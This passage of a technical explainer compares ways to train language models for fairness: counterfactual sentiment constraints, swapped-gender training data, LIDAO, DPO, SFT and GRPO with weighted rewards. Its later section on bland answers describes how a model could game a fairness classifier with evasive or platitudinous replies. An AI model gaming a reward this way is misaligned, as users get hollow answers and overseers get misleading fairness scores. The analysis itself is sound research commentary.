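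The amendment also describes detecting and correcting bias as a substantial public interest. Its new Article 4a lets developers of any AI system or model process sensitive personal data for this purpose when strictly necessary. It does not require developers to look for bias in systems or models outside the high-risk category. Sensitive data includes race, religion and health, but not sex, so the change matters more for work on racial bias than for the gender targets in these experiments.

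## Requiring similar text whichever group is named

A target share controls which people a model writes about, but not how it describes them. A model could devote half of its biographies to women and still make those biographies less flattering than men's. A counterfactual constraint controls the description by requiring the continuation to stay the same in a chosen respect, such as how positive it sounds, when only the name, country or occupation in the prompt changes.

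Huang, Zhang and colleagues, working mainly at DeepMind, defined such a constraint in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation* (2019) and trained models towards it. They first had GPT-2 continue "My friend is a baker, and we" 1,000 times, then repeated this with "an accountant" in place of "a baker". Google's sentiment classifier rated the texts about the baker as more positive.

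### The distance between two sets of sentiment scores

Let S(x) be the sentiment score, from 0 to 1, of a text the model generates from the prompt x, and let x̃ be the same prompt with another group in it. A simple test would choose a threshold τ and compare how many texts score above it, but the result would depend on the threshold. Huang and colleagues average over all thresholds instead, which gives the Wasserstein-1 distance:

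$$W_1\bigl(P_S(x),P_S(\tilde x)\bigr)=E_{\tau\sim U[0,1]}\,\bigl|P(S(x)>\tau)-P(S(\tilde x)>\tau)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model writes four texts about a baker, with scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and four about an accountant, with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.55, three of the baker texts and two of the accountant texts count as positive. With a threshold of 0.85, one of each does, so the difference disappears. For samples of equal size, the distance is the average gap between the sorted scores, here (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/4 = 0.1. For GPT-2's real texts about the two jobs, it was 0.13.

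The distance also reflects differences that an average misses. If every text about one group scores 0.5, while half the texts about another score 0 and the other half score 1, the averages are equal but the distance is 0.5.

A model is counterfactually fair for sentiment if this distance stays below a tolerance ε for every prompt and every swap. Huang and colleagues also use two summary measures, where M is the number of sentence templates and K the number of groups:

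$$\text{Individual}=\frac{2}{MK(K-1)}\sum_{m}\sum_{\{a,\tilde a\}}W_1\bigl(P_S(x^m_a),P_S(x^m_{\tilde a})\bigr),\qquad \text{Group}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_a W_1\bigl(P_S^{a},P_S^{*}\bigr)$$

The individual measure compares groups within each template and averages the results. The group measure pools all the texts about a group, $P_S^a$, and compares them with all the texts about everyone, $P_S^*$. Lower values of both measures are fairer. Suppose texts from one template always score 0.8 for bakers and 0.4 for accountants, and texts from another do the reverse. The individual measure is then 0.4, but the group measure is 0 because the two biases cancel.

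The tests used ten templates for each attribute and covered 10 countries, 29 occupations and 34 first names, with 1,000 texts per prompt. The researchers chose countries about which their model wrote especially positive or negative texts, so the results don't represent countries in general. Whether sentiment should be equal across countries is also debatable. Libya had a civil war, so it is reasonable for a model trained on news to continue "Libya is" less positively than "Iceland is". Huang and colleagues leave the choice of requirement to others, such as lawmakers or regulators.

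Matched prompts remain a common test. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) generates them from 1,508 stereotypes, and *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) varies age, gender and nationality in requests for advice.

### Two penalties on the model's internal representations

Generating hundreds of texts at every training step would cost too much. Huang and colleagues therefore compare the model's internal representations of the two prompts, the lists of numbers from which it computes its next predictions. They train in three steps:

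1. They train a language model in the usual way.
2. They train a small classifier to tell positive from negative sentences using the model's internal representations. Google's sentiment classifier supplies the labels.
3. They continue training the language model on passages that contain one of the listed names, countries or occupations, and add a fairness penalty to the loss.

The loss in the third step is

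$$L(x)=L_{\text{LM}}(x)+\lambda\,d\bigl(h(x),h(\tilde x)\bigr)$$

where h(x) is the internal representation just after the group word, d is one minus the cosine similarity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The embedding penalty compares the averages of the last two layers directly. The sentiment penalty first passes both representations through the classifier, so that ideally only differences related to sentiment count. Neither penalty guarantees that the distance ends up below ε.

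The table shows the results for occupations in a model with 708 million parameters trained on news articles. A continuation counts as relevant if a separate model rates it as similar enough in meaning to the prompt.

| Penalty | λ | Perplexity | Relevant continuations | Continuations that mention the occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.9 | 17.9% | 9.9% |
| Embedding | 1 | 17.6 | 12.8% | 5.6% |
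| | 10 | 17.8 | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| | 100 | 18.5 | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| Sentiment | 10 | 17.6 | 14.5% | 6.4% |
| | 100 | 17.7 | 10.8% | 4.5% |
| | 1,000 | 17.9 | 8.4% | 2.4% |

Both penalties reduced both measures of bias, and a larger λ usually reduced them further. At a similar level of individual fairness, the sentiment penalty preserved more relevance. Perplexity barely changed, even on articles containing the listed words, but relevance fell by 19% to 67%. Perplexity is a poor measure of this loss of relevance because it averages over every word in an article, and few of those words depend on anyone's job.

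A model can fully satisfy the constraint by ignoring the group. With the embedding penalty at λ = 1,000, the model almost stopped using the occupation. Starting from the same random seed, it produced nearly the same meaningless sentence about "hiring and replication" for a new sheriff and a new designer.

The sentiment penalty also reduced bias when people rated the texts, though the test covered only two pairs of prompts, with 50 texts per prompt. The distance between the ratings fell from 0.333 to 0.056 for prompts naming a designer and an accountant, and from 0.291 to 0.155 for prompts naming Libya and Iceland.

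### Adding swapped sentences to the training data

*Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced counterfactual data augmentation, which aims to break the association between gender and other words without a penalty. The method adds gender-swapped copies of the training sentences, as Trhlik and colleagues later did for a whole pretraining corpus. If "The engineer said that" leads to "he" 80 times and "she" 20 times, the enlarged data contain 100 of each, and training with the ordinary loss moves the model towards giving the two words equal probability.

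Requiring similar text is much stricter than requiring equal sentiment. In a fully mirrored corpus, every sentence about a woman has a matching sentence about a man that appears equally often. A model that learned this corpus perfectly would write about men and women in exactly the same way, apart from the gendered words.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on a small recurrent language model, an older type. They measured bias as the difference in an occupation's log-probability after "He is a" and after "She is a". Swapping every listed word reduced this bias by 85% and raised perplexity only from 83.4 to 83.6. A version that avoided some errors reduced bias by 46%. The comparison favours the simple version because the test also uses simple swaps.

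Simple swapping produces plenty of bad text:

- **Names:** A passage about Queen Elizabeth can turn into one about Elizabeth, "he" and a king, as *It's All in the Name* (2019) points out.
- **Grammar:** "Her" sometimes corresponds to "his" and sometimes to "him", so a program needs the part of speech to convert "her teacher was proud of her" correctly.
- **Facts:** *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) repeats an example in which a man has hot flashes because of menopause.
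- **Unequal pairs:** The list that Lu and colleagues used pairs "governor" with "matron" and "tutors" with "governesses", so a simple swap would give a US state a matron.

These errors may be fairly rare. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal* (2022) reports that 22 of 500 swapped sentences checked (4.4%) were wrong. Most of the 22 had mismatched pronouns, including one that called the baseball pitcher Onelki Garcia "she".

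The careful version does not swap a gendered word if it refers to a named person. *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) argues that this keeps many of the associations the method should remove, because real text is full of names. *It's All in the Name* addresses this by swapping the names too. It pairs male and female names using US records of how common each name is and how strongly it indicates gender.

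Swapping gendered words is harder in languages with more grammatical gender, because one swap can require changes to several other words. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) avoids writing rules for these changes by swapping the gendered words in the English sentence and having an existing system translate the result. The translations may then inherit that system's gender bias.

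### LIDAO: removing only the link between group and sentiment

Both full swapping and the embedding penalty discourage a model from writing differently about different groups in any respect. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *LIDAO* that such interventions are "overkill". They call a model fair if the mutual information I(g; a) between the sentiment g of a finished text and the group a it mentions is zero, so knowing the group gives no information about the sentiment. A model can achieve this by always sounding equally positive or by never revealing anyone's gender, but both options rule out much ordinary writing.

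Their theorem gives a weaker condition that is still sufficient. At each step t, the next token $x_t$ may carry new information about sentiment or about the group, but not about both:

$$I(g;x_t\mid x_{<t})=0\quad\text{or}\quad I(a;x_t\mid x_{<t})=0$$

To see why this works, let u be the probability, given the words so far, that the finished text will be positive, and v the probability that it will be about a woman. A new word can raise or lower either probability, but the average change over all possible next words is zero. If each new word can change only one of the two, the average of u × v also stays at its starting value. In the finished text, u and v are each 0 or 1, so this average is the share of texts that are both positive and about a woman. If 60% of texts are positive and 50% are about women, 30% must be both, as independence requires.

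The word "she" can therefore determine the gender, provided that it doesn't change the probability that the text will be positive. The word "won" can make the text positive later. A model that tends to write more negative text after "she" violates the condition when it writes that pronoun.

LIDAO applies this idea while the model generates text. Before each token, it temporarily adjusts a few parameters to weaken the token's link with sentiment or with gender, focusing on whichever link is easier to remove. It then restores the original parameters, so the model isn't permanently fine-tuned. LIDAO can only estimate the two links, so the theorem doesn't guarantee fairness in practice.

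*LIDAO* used 175 pairs of prompts designed to provoke toxic or biased text. It mainly compared its method with UDDIA, a similar one that removes both kinds of information at every step. In the table, the first number is the difference between texts about men and women, multiplied by 100, and the second is perplexity measured by a larger GPT-2 model.

| Model and measure | Unmodified | UDDIA | LIDAO |
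|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, sentiment | 4.4 / 22.2 | 2.8 / 32.3 | 0.3 / 27.5 |
| OPT, sentiment | 1.0 / 23.6 | 5.4 / 62.8 | 0.03 / 40.2 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct, sentiment | 6.4 / 27.4 | 4.5 / 29.0 | 3.0 / 30.9 |
| GPT-2 Large, toxicity | 9.4 / 22.2 | 11.7 / 33.3 | 9.9 / 31.5 |
| OPT, toxicity | 0.8 / 23.6 | 1.7 / 39.8 | 0.0 / 37.2 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct, toxicity | 12.6 / 27.4 | 14.9 / 29.3 | 10.2 / 28.0 |

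A third measure was regard, the attitude a text expresses towards a person. Across all nine comparisons, LIDAO had less bias than UDDIA in eight and lower perplexity in eight. The lower perplexity supports the argument that removing less information preserves fluency. But LIDAO's perplexity was always higher than the unmodified model's, and in GPT-2 LIDAO slightly increased the toxicity gap.

Some of the differences are too small to mean much. OPT generated 1,750 texts whose sentiment scores had a standard deviation of about 0.45, so chance could easily produce a gap of two points between men and women. The fall from 1.0 to 0.03 is well within that range.

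The theorem also covers only groups that the generated text mentions. In Huang and colleagues' templates, the prompt names the group, and the continuation may never mention it again. For such cases, Liu and colleagues extend LIDAO to encourage the model to restate the group. This extension, eLIDAO, has no similar guarantee, but it showed less bias than LIDAO in all nine comparisons when they also counted gender in the prompts.

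### Matching the quality of chatbot answers

Sentiment is a poor measure of whether a chatbot gives two users equally good advice. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues at Meta (2026) compare answers by their reward model scores. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race (Black or white) or gender. They labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, and applied the constraint only to pairs where it should not.

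The experiments started from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model fine-tuned on conversations with no mention of people. This model treated groups alike but was not very helpful. Ordinary reinforcement learning made it more helpful but also more biased. One reason is that the reward model scored the same answer higher when the prompt mentioned a man or a white person. Another is that training never compared the answers to two versions of a prompt that named different groups.

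Demir and colleagues tried four ways to add that comparison. The most literal one penalises any difference between the next-token probabilities under the two prompts. It did well on tests with fixed answer options, but much worse when three language models judged free text. The paired answers started alike and then diverged.

The most successful version also swaps gendered or racial words, but only in order to score an answer. Let y be an answer to the prompt x, y′ an answer to its counterpart x′, r the reward, and τ a program that swaps the group words in an answer. Training then reduces

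$$\tfrac12\bigl(E[r(x,y)]-E[r(x,\tau(y'))]\bigr)^2+\tfrac12\bigl(E[r(x',y')]-E[r(x',\tau(y))]\bigr)^2$$

Each bracket compares two sets of answers under the same prompt, so a fixed bonus for male prompts cancels out. This version scored best with the judges and kept most of the gain in helpfulness. However, all four methods only slowed the growth of bias.

### When a better score makes the text less equal

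All of these methods depend on an automatic score, which can miss important aspects of a text. Ernst, Marton and colleagues, in *Bias Mitigation for Large Language Models using Adversarial Learning*, give the example of a speaker who is happy and relieved that some Black people have gone. The sentence has positive sentiment but expresses contempt for the people it mentions. *Bias Beyond English* (2023) also found that sentiment classifiers have biases of their own, with very different patterns in different models.

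Islam (2026), in *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, tested whether improving one score also improves others. The study used persuasive messages about climate and energy that three language models had written for particular audiences, including 660 pairs of messages whose intended audiences differed only in gender and 1,980 pairs whose audiences differed only in age. Islam edited the finished messages and did not fine-tune the models.

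The first objective was to bring the two messages' scores on the Persuasion Bias Index (PBI) closer together. The PBI uses word lists to score how much a message expresses agency, certainty and commands. Of the three methods tested, one replaced words by rule, and the other two used rewrites by a Qwen model, one with a filter and one without. Three other language models then rated how much the messages in each pair differed in assertiveness, certainty, directive force and warmth, on a scale from 0 to 3. The table shows the results for gender.

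| Method | Average PBI gap | Change in DeepSeek's rating | Change in Gemma's rating | Change in Olmo's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 0.727 | – | – | – |
| Word replacement | 0.309 | +0.115 | +0.053 | +0.063 |
| Qwen rewrites | 0.565 | +0.104 | +0.090 | +0.103 |
| Filtered Qwen rewrites | 0.504 | +0.035 | +0.033 | +0.046 |

Every method reduced the PBI gap, but all three judges rated the messages as less alike than before, and the same happened for age. Word replacement cut the PBI gap by more than half, so a developer who looked only at that score would have considered it a clear success.

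In a second experiment, DeepSeek kept only the rewrites that it rated as bringing the two messages closer together. This time the improvement largely held in Gemma's and Olmo's ratings too. With the study's proposed method, which edits at most one message in a pair, Gemma's average rating of the difference fell by 0.022 for gender and 0.026 for age, and Olmo's fell by 0.041 and 0.025. These are tiny changes on a three-point scale, partly because the method left more than 60% of pairs unedited. Automatic checks also flagged a possible change of meaning in almost a quarter of all pairs, and one rewrite turned a message for young women into one for senior women.

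A lower score from the classifier used in training is weak evidence of fairness, because training aims to lower that score. The evidence is better when a separate measure also improves, as it did for Huang and colleagues, who used Google's classifier for training labels and checked the results with two others. Developers should also use the same judge to rate texts from before and after training, because judges can differ. Gemma and Olmo gave identical ratings in only 25% to 69% of cases, depending on the question, and Olmo's were consistently higher.

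Even when automatic judges agree with each other, readers may judge the text differently. In Islam's study, one person rated 160 pairs, and those ratings had a correlation of only 0.21 to 0.35 with the language models' ratings. Fine-tuning may make this problem worse than editing does, because it adjusts the model against the same score thousands of times. Fine-tuning also can't correct a difference that the score doesn't measure. The messages for women contained more warm words than those for men, but the PBI doesn't measure warmth, so a model could eliminate the PBI gap and still address women more warmly.

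## Training on examples, preference pairs and rewards

After choosing a fairness requirement, a developer must decide how to train the model to meet it. The model can imitate examples that meet the requirement, learn from pairs of answers in which one meets it better, or write its own answers and receive a score for each. Training for the same requirement can succeed with one of these methods and fail almost completely with another.

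### PALMS: 80 hand-written answers

An early OpenAI project used only examples. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) first wrote down positions on eight sensitive topics, such as opposing harmful stereotypes and treating beauty as subjective. A professional writer then answered 80 questions in line with these positions, in 40 to 340 words each. Ten questions targeted topics on which GPT-3 had done badly, and the other 70 covered broad subjects such as housing policy in San Francisco.

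They fine-tuned GPT-3 models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on these answers. Raters who did not know which model had written each text judged that the fine-tuned models' texts matched the positions better, and toxicity scores fell. The largest models improved most. A control model trained on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia had toxicity scores between those of the original and fine-tuned models, so training on well-written text explains only part of the drop. On most capability tests, the largest fine-tuned model was within 1% of the original's accuracy.

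Fine-tuning replaced some stereotypes with new ones. The original models' most common descriptive words for Jewish people included derogatory terms, while the fine-tuned models tended to use "intelligence". For women, the new words included "independent" but also "tomboy".

The PALMS answers demonstrated a general attitude, so only human raters could judge whether a model had learned it. Training methods are easier to compare when the model is taught a rule that a program can check.

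### A rule for every sentence

*Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) compared several methods on such a rule. The rule requires every description of a worker to contain at least one word from a list of ten agentic words and one from a list of ten communal words. Psychologists distinguish agentic words, such as "confident", "assertive" and "independent", which describe someone who acts and leads, from communal words, such as "caring", "supportive" and "loyal", which describe someone who looks after others. Mahesh chose the rule because earlier research found that language models wrote reference letters that presented men as leaders and women as warm.

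For each of 20 occupations, the model has to complete a sentence such as "The nurse was" in 8 to 15 words. This length limit is a pointwise constraint that the prompt does not mention, so the model has to learn it during training.

For supervised fine-tuning, a program wrote 750 examples by inserting words from the two lists into 18 templates, which produced sentences like "Known for being confident yet caring, the nurse excelled." Training minimises the loss on the response y to the prompt x:

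$$L_{\text{SFT}}=-E_{(x,y)}\sum_t\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Training on examples directly makes their sentences more probable. Developers often compute the loss on only the response tokens. PALMS also included the question tokens, at a tenth of the weight.

For DPO, Mahesh used 750 pairs. In one of them, the preferred text is "ambitious and caring in their innovative designs" and the rejected text is "ambitious and driven to create bold structures". The loss comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

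$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-E\bigl[\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\log m(y^+)-\beta\log m(y^-)\bigr)\bigr],\qquad m(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here y⁺ is the preferred text, y⁻ is the rejected text, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The ratio m(y) divides a text's probability under the model in training by its probability under π_ref, a frozen copy of the model from before training.

Rafailov and colleagues derive the loss in three steps:

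1. They assume that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ with probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where r is an unknown reward.
2. The best model for a reward with a KL penalty has probabilities proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), the same formula as in the biography experiments. The reward must therefore equal β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt.
3. That term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, so the model's own probabilities can take the place of a reward model.

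The loss depends only on the gap between the two texts' ratios. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose training halves the probability of the preferred text and cuts the probability of the rejected text to a hundredth of its starting value. With β = 0.1, the value Mahesh used, the loss falls to 0.517, even though the model is now half as likely to write the preferred text.

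Another method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), tries to remove gender from the model's internal representations. A classifier learns to tell apart the representations of 39 pairs of words such as "king" and "queen". Its weights w point in the direction that best separates them, and the method subtracts that direction from each representation h:

$$h'=h-\frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

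It then trains a new classifier on what remains and repeats the subtraction until the classifier does little better than guessing. This took 23 to 26 rounds and about 20 seconds, compared with roughly three hours for SFT or DPO.

Constrained decoding enforces the rule while the model generates text, without changing the model. A program called Ctrl-G tracks which kinds of words a sentence already contains and lets the sentence end only when it satisfies the rule. Mahesh tried one version that required either kind of word and one that required both.

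### Results for the joint rule

SFT, DPO and INLP started from the chatbot Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while constrained decoding used the much older GPT-2 Large. The table's word-pair column gives how many of the 100 possible pairs of one agentic and one communal word appeared.

| Method | Both kinds | One kind | Neither | Word pairs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 99.87% | 0.11% | 0.03% | 100 | 67.8 |
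| DPO | 4.51% | 29.21% | 66.29% | 24 | 76.8 |
| INLP | 0.09% | 4.78% | 95.13% | 4 | 33.6 |
| Constrained decoding, either kind | 0% | 99.69% | 0.31% | 0 | 20.3 |
| Constrained decoding, both kinds | 100% | 0% | 0% | 13 | 29.5 |

Constrained decoding with the "either" rule never produced a sentence that met the joint rule. Of the sentences it produced, 72% had only agentic words and 28% had only communal ones. The program searched for the most probable allowed sentences, and a second trait word usually makes a sentence less probable. The stricter version always produced sentences that met the joint rule, but it repeatedly used a few combinations such as "confident and caring".

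The perplexity figures are a poor measure of fluency here because they were computed with GPT-2, which also wrote the constrained sentences. GPT-2 assigns high probability to its own text, which lowers the perplexity. According to the abstract, constrained decoding severely reduces fluency, yet its perplexity was less than half that of SFT.

INLP's failure is also unsurprising, because the method used no information about the rule, and removing gender information would not lead a model to add two kinds of adjectives.

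The SFT model used all 100 word pairs and chose the words on each list almost equally often. Mahesh concludes that it learned how to combine the traits and did not just memorise templates. But imitation alone could explain the even spread, because the program that wrote the examples drew on the same lists. A model that had only learned to fill in the 18 templates would also score close to 100%, because the test counts only words from those lists. Fifteen of the 20 occupations had also appeared in training.

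### Was it DPO or the pairs?

Mahesh argues that DPO failed because a preference pair encodes a ranking, not a requirement for two things at once. A model can lower the loss by making balanced sentences slightly more likely while still writing mostly unbalanced ones. According to the paper, this limitation applies to all methods that learn from pairs, including reinforcement learning from human feedback.

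The point about ranking is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow. For the loss, "contains both kinds of words" is a single yes/no property, however many parts it has. Suppose a model's sentences contain both kinds 2% of the time, one kind 18% of the time and neither 80% of the time. If sentences with both kinds get a reward of 1 and all others get 0, then with β = 0.1 the formula in the second step of the derivation multiplies the odds of a sentence with both kinds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The model then produces such sentences 99.8% of the time. A preference method could reach this solution if the reward could be inferred from its pairs.

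The preference pairs in this experiment showed only part of the constraint. The rejected texts had only one kind of trait word, so the pairs showed the model that using one kind is worse than using both. As described, the pairs never compared a balanced text with one that had neither kind. If the model in the example stopped writing sentences with only one kind and left the rest in proportion, it would rank every pair correctly. However, only 2.4% of its sentences would comply, and the other 97.6% would have no trait words.

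This could explain why two-thirds of the DPO model's sentences were neutral, but not why 29% still had one kind of word, which is what the pairs taught it to avoid. The source of the pairs may be part of the reason. Rafailov and colleagues recommend taking both texts in each pair from the model about to be trained. If that isn't possible, they first fine-tune the model on the preferred texts. Mahesh describes neither step, so the model may have learned to rank sentences it would rarely write, with little effect on those it does write.

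DPO can also make the preferred text less probable. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small models on single prompts with one-word answers. When they taught OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. They found the problem is worse when the model represents the two answers similarly. In another experiment, they used DPO to train Llama 3 8B to refuse harmful requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Leaving out the pairs whose two answers the model represented most similarly prevented the drop.

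Mahesh's example pair looks vulnerable to the same effect, since both texts begin with "ambitious and". *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) adds that the lost probability can shift to answers that were already likely, which here would be neutral sentences. Mahesh doesn't report how the probability of the preferred texts changed, so this explanation is untested.

It is unclear whether DPO made the model avoid trait words, as the paper suggests. Three other chatbots that received no training on the task used neither kind of trait word in 80% to 87% of their sentences, and never used both. The DPO model was somewhat closer to the rule than they were. The comparison does not include Llama 3.1 8B before training, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

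In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) provide a better test of whether preference pairs can teach a model to meet several requirements at once. Their prompts contained up to five checkable instructions, such as ones about length or required words. In each pair, the preferred answer followed all of them and the rejected answer broke at least one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 32,000 prompts, using either DPO or group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy on IFEval, a standard test of such instructions, and on IFBench, which uses unfamiliar ones.

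| Starting model | Test | Before | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | IFEval | 72.8% | 76.9% | 85.8% |
| | IFBench | 20.7% | 25.2% | 28.6% |
| After SFT and DPO | IFEval | 81.1% | 79.7% | 89.7% |
| | IFBench | 25.5% | 29.3% | 30.6% |

DPO improved three of the four results, so a model can learn from preference pairs to meet several requirements at once. GRPO was consistently better. However, the prompts stated the requirements, and following a stated requirement is easier than discovering an unstated rule.

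In a preference pair, each answer may meet a requirement that the other misses. For example, if a prompt asks for both an agentic and a communal word, each answer may have only one of them, so neither is a good example of following both requirements. To solve this, *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following* (2025) replaces each instruction that the preferred answer broke with its opposite, so that the answer follows every instruction.

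Examples are probably still the better starting point for a rule that a model almost never follows on its own. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) found that even DPO depends mainly on the quality of the preferred answers. A fairer comparison would be to train one model by SFT on the preferred answers from the pairs, and another by DPO with neutral texts among the rejected answers. Each run would take only three to four hours.

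### Do the right words make a description fair?

A sentence can pass Mahesh's test and still be demeaning. For example, "The nurse was caring and helpful but never confident enough to lead" passes because it contains both kinds of words. Wan and Chang (2024) say that matching words against lists does not classify agency accurately. In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, they introduce a benchmark that measures how much agency a model attributes to different demographic groups.

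A bigger problem is that the rule never compares groups. The prompts name an occupation but no gender, and the test does not count pronouns. A model could call every nurse "she" and every engineer "he", or describe women as "helpful and independent" and men as "dominant and loyal", and still comply perfectly.

The rule also excludes much harmless writing, such as "The plumber was late because the van had broken down again", which has no trait words but isn't unfair. A distributional constraint would be closer to the original concern about reference letters. It could require agentic and communal words each to be equally common in texts about women and men, without restricting what any single sentence says.

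### GRPO on discrimination in Chinese contexts

Reinforcement learning works with texts that the model writes itself, so a developer needs a way to score them but no finished examples. Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train a second model, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, replaces the critic with a comparison between several answers to the same prompt:

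1. The model writes G answers to a prompt.
2. A reward function gives each answer a score $r_i$.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the group's average and divides by the standard deviation:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. It makes answers with a positive $\hat A_i$ more probable and those with a negative one less probable. In simplified form:

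$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

The full algorithm also limits the size of each step and usually includes a KL penalty. If four answers score 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the values of $\hat A_i$ are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Scores of 0.93, 0.92, 0.91 and 0.90 produce the same four values. The model can therefore learn from a group in which every answer is biased, because the least biased one still gets a positive value. But the algorithm also gives tiny differences between four good answers as much weight as large ones.

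*Multi-Reward GRPO Fine-Tuning for De-biasing Large Language Models* (Deng and Ji, 2025) uses GRPO to train a model against regional, ethnic and occupational discrimination in China, which the usual American benchmarks hardly cover. DeepSeek's model, ChatGPT and Claude generated 3,000 to 4,000 prompts and responses in English, and the researchers labelled each as neutral or discriminatory. Llama 3.1 wrote four answers to each prompt, and a classifier trained on the labels supplied the fairness reward.

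The abstract speaks of rewards for fairness, neutrality and language quality. In the formulas, fairness and neutrality are the same number, the probability $R_{\text{fair}}$ that the classifier gives to the label "neutral". Five other scores make up the reward for form:

$$\text{Form}=0.30R_{\text{relevance}}+0.25R_{\text{length}}+0.20R_{\text{no copying}}+0.15R_{\text{fluency}}+0.10R_{\text{no repetition}}$$

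The total reward is a weighted average:

$$R=\frac{w_{\text{fair}}R_{\text{fair}}+w_{\text{form}}\,\text{Form}}{w_{\text{fair}}+w_{\text{form}}}$$

The weights change so that training first emphasises well-formed answers and later fairness.

| Part of training | Weight on fairness | Weight on form | Fairness as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 30% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 33% |
| Middle 40% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% |
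| Last 30% | 1.4 | 0.8 | 64% |

Training raised the fairness score from 0.74 to 0.93 and relevance from 0.81 to 0.84, while fluency fell from 0.88 to 0.87. However, the fairness scores appear to come from the same classifier that supplied the reward, and Deng and Ji report no human ratings. The classifier was right on 99.7% of its validation examples, but these came from the same AI-written collection as its training data. Deng and Ji also don't compare their method with SFT, DPO or a reward for fairness alone, so the study doesn't show whether the six-part reward was necessary.

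### Why a weighted reward is a penalty

A low fairness score lowers the reward, but good form can make up for it. Suppose late in training one answer scores 0.6 for fairness and 0.9 for form, and another scores 0.8 and 0.5. Their rewards are 0.71 and 0.69, so GRPO favours the less fair answer. At these weights, a gain of 0.175 in form offsets a loss of 0.1 in fairness. Early in training, a gain of only 0.05 in form offsets the same loss.

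A constraint would exclude this trade. It could ask for the best possible form among models whose average fairness score is at least 0.9:

$$\max_\theta\;E[\text{Form}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad E[R_{\text{fair}}]\ge 0.9$$

The weighted reward, like the reward with a KL penalty in the biography experiments, does not set a target level. The final score of 0.93 depended on the weights, the data and the length of training, so a developer would have to try different weights to reach a chosen level. The FARO method instead sets an explicit tolerance.

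Neither formula compares groups. An average of 0.93 could come from answers about one province that score 0.99 and answers about another that score 0.87. A developer who wanted the model to treat the two provinces equally would have to include the difference between their scores in the reward or the constraint.

Pyatkin and colleagues used a reward that lies between a weighted sum and a constraint. An answer that follows the user's checkable instructions gets a bonus if a general reward model also rates it highly, and a deduction if it doesn't. An answer that breaks all the instructions gets neither, so good writing cannot make up for breaking them. The same design could count an answer's quality only if the answer passes a fairness check, but it would not guarantee how often the model's answers pass.

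### Earning the reward with bland answers

A model can most safely get a high probability of "neutral" by saying very little. If a user asks whether people from a certain province are dishonest, the model can reply that every region has all kinds of people. That answer is reasonable here, but it would be a poor response to a question about why the stereotype exists or how it affects job applicants. In the fairness formula as Deng and Ji write it, the classifier receives only the answer, so a short "Yes, that is generally true" could count as neutral even after a discriminatory question.

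The relevance score only weakly discourages the model from changing the subject. It takes the similarity in meaning between the prompt and the answer, which ranges from −1 to 1, and rescales it to between 0 and 1. If an evasive answer lowers the similarity from 0.8 to 0.2 late in training, the total reward falls by about 0.03, and a rise of five percentage points in the probability of "neutral" would offset that loss. Average relevance rose slightly, which suggests that the model did not evade questions on a large scale, but a platitude that stays on topic would also score well.

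There are clearer signs of evasion in *BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026), which compared DPO, PPO and GRPO on Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters. Nearly half of its roughly 21,000 prompts came from an enlarged version of the dataset created for *BiasDPO* (Allam, 2024), an early use of DPO against gender, racial and religious bias. DPO learned from fixed preference pairs, while PPO and GRPO learned from a reward model that scores bias. BOLD and RealToxicityPrompts test how toxic a model's continuations are. The study used only the ambiguous questions from BBQ.

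| Measure | Before | DPO | PPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity on BOLD | 0.029 | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | 0.028 | 0.023 | 0.026 | 0.020 |
| Accuracy on ambiguous BBQ questions | 27.5% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 31.2% |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | 38.4% | 39.4% | 39.3% | 39.4% |
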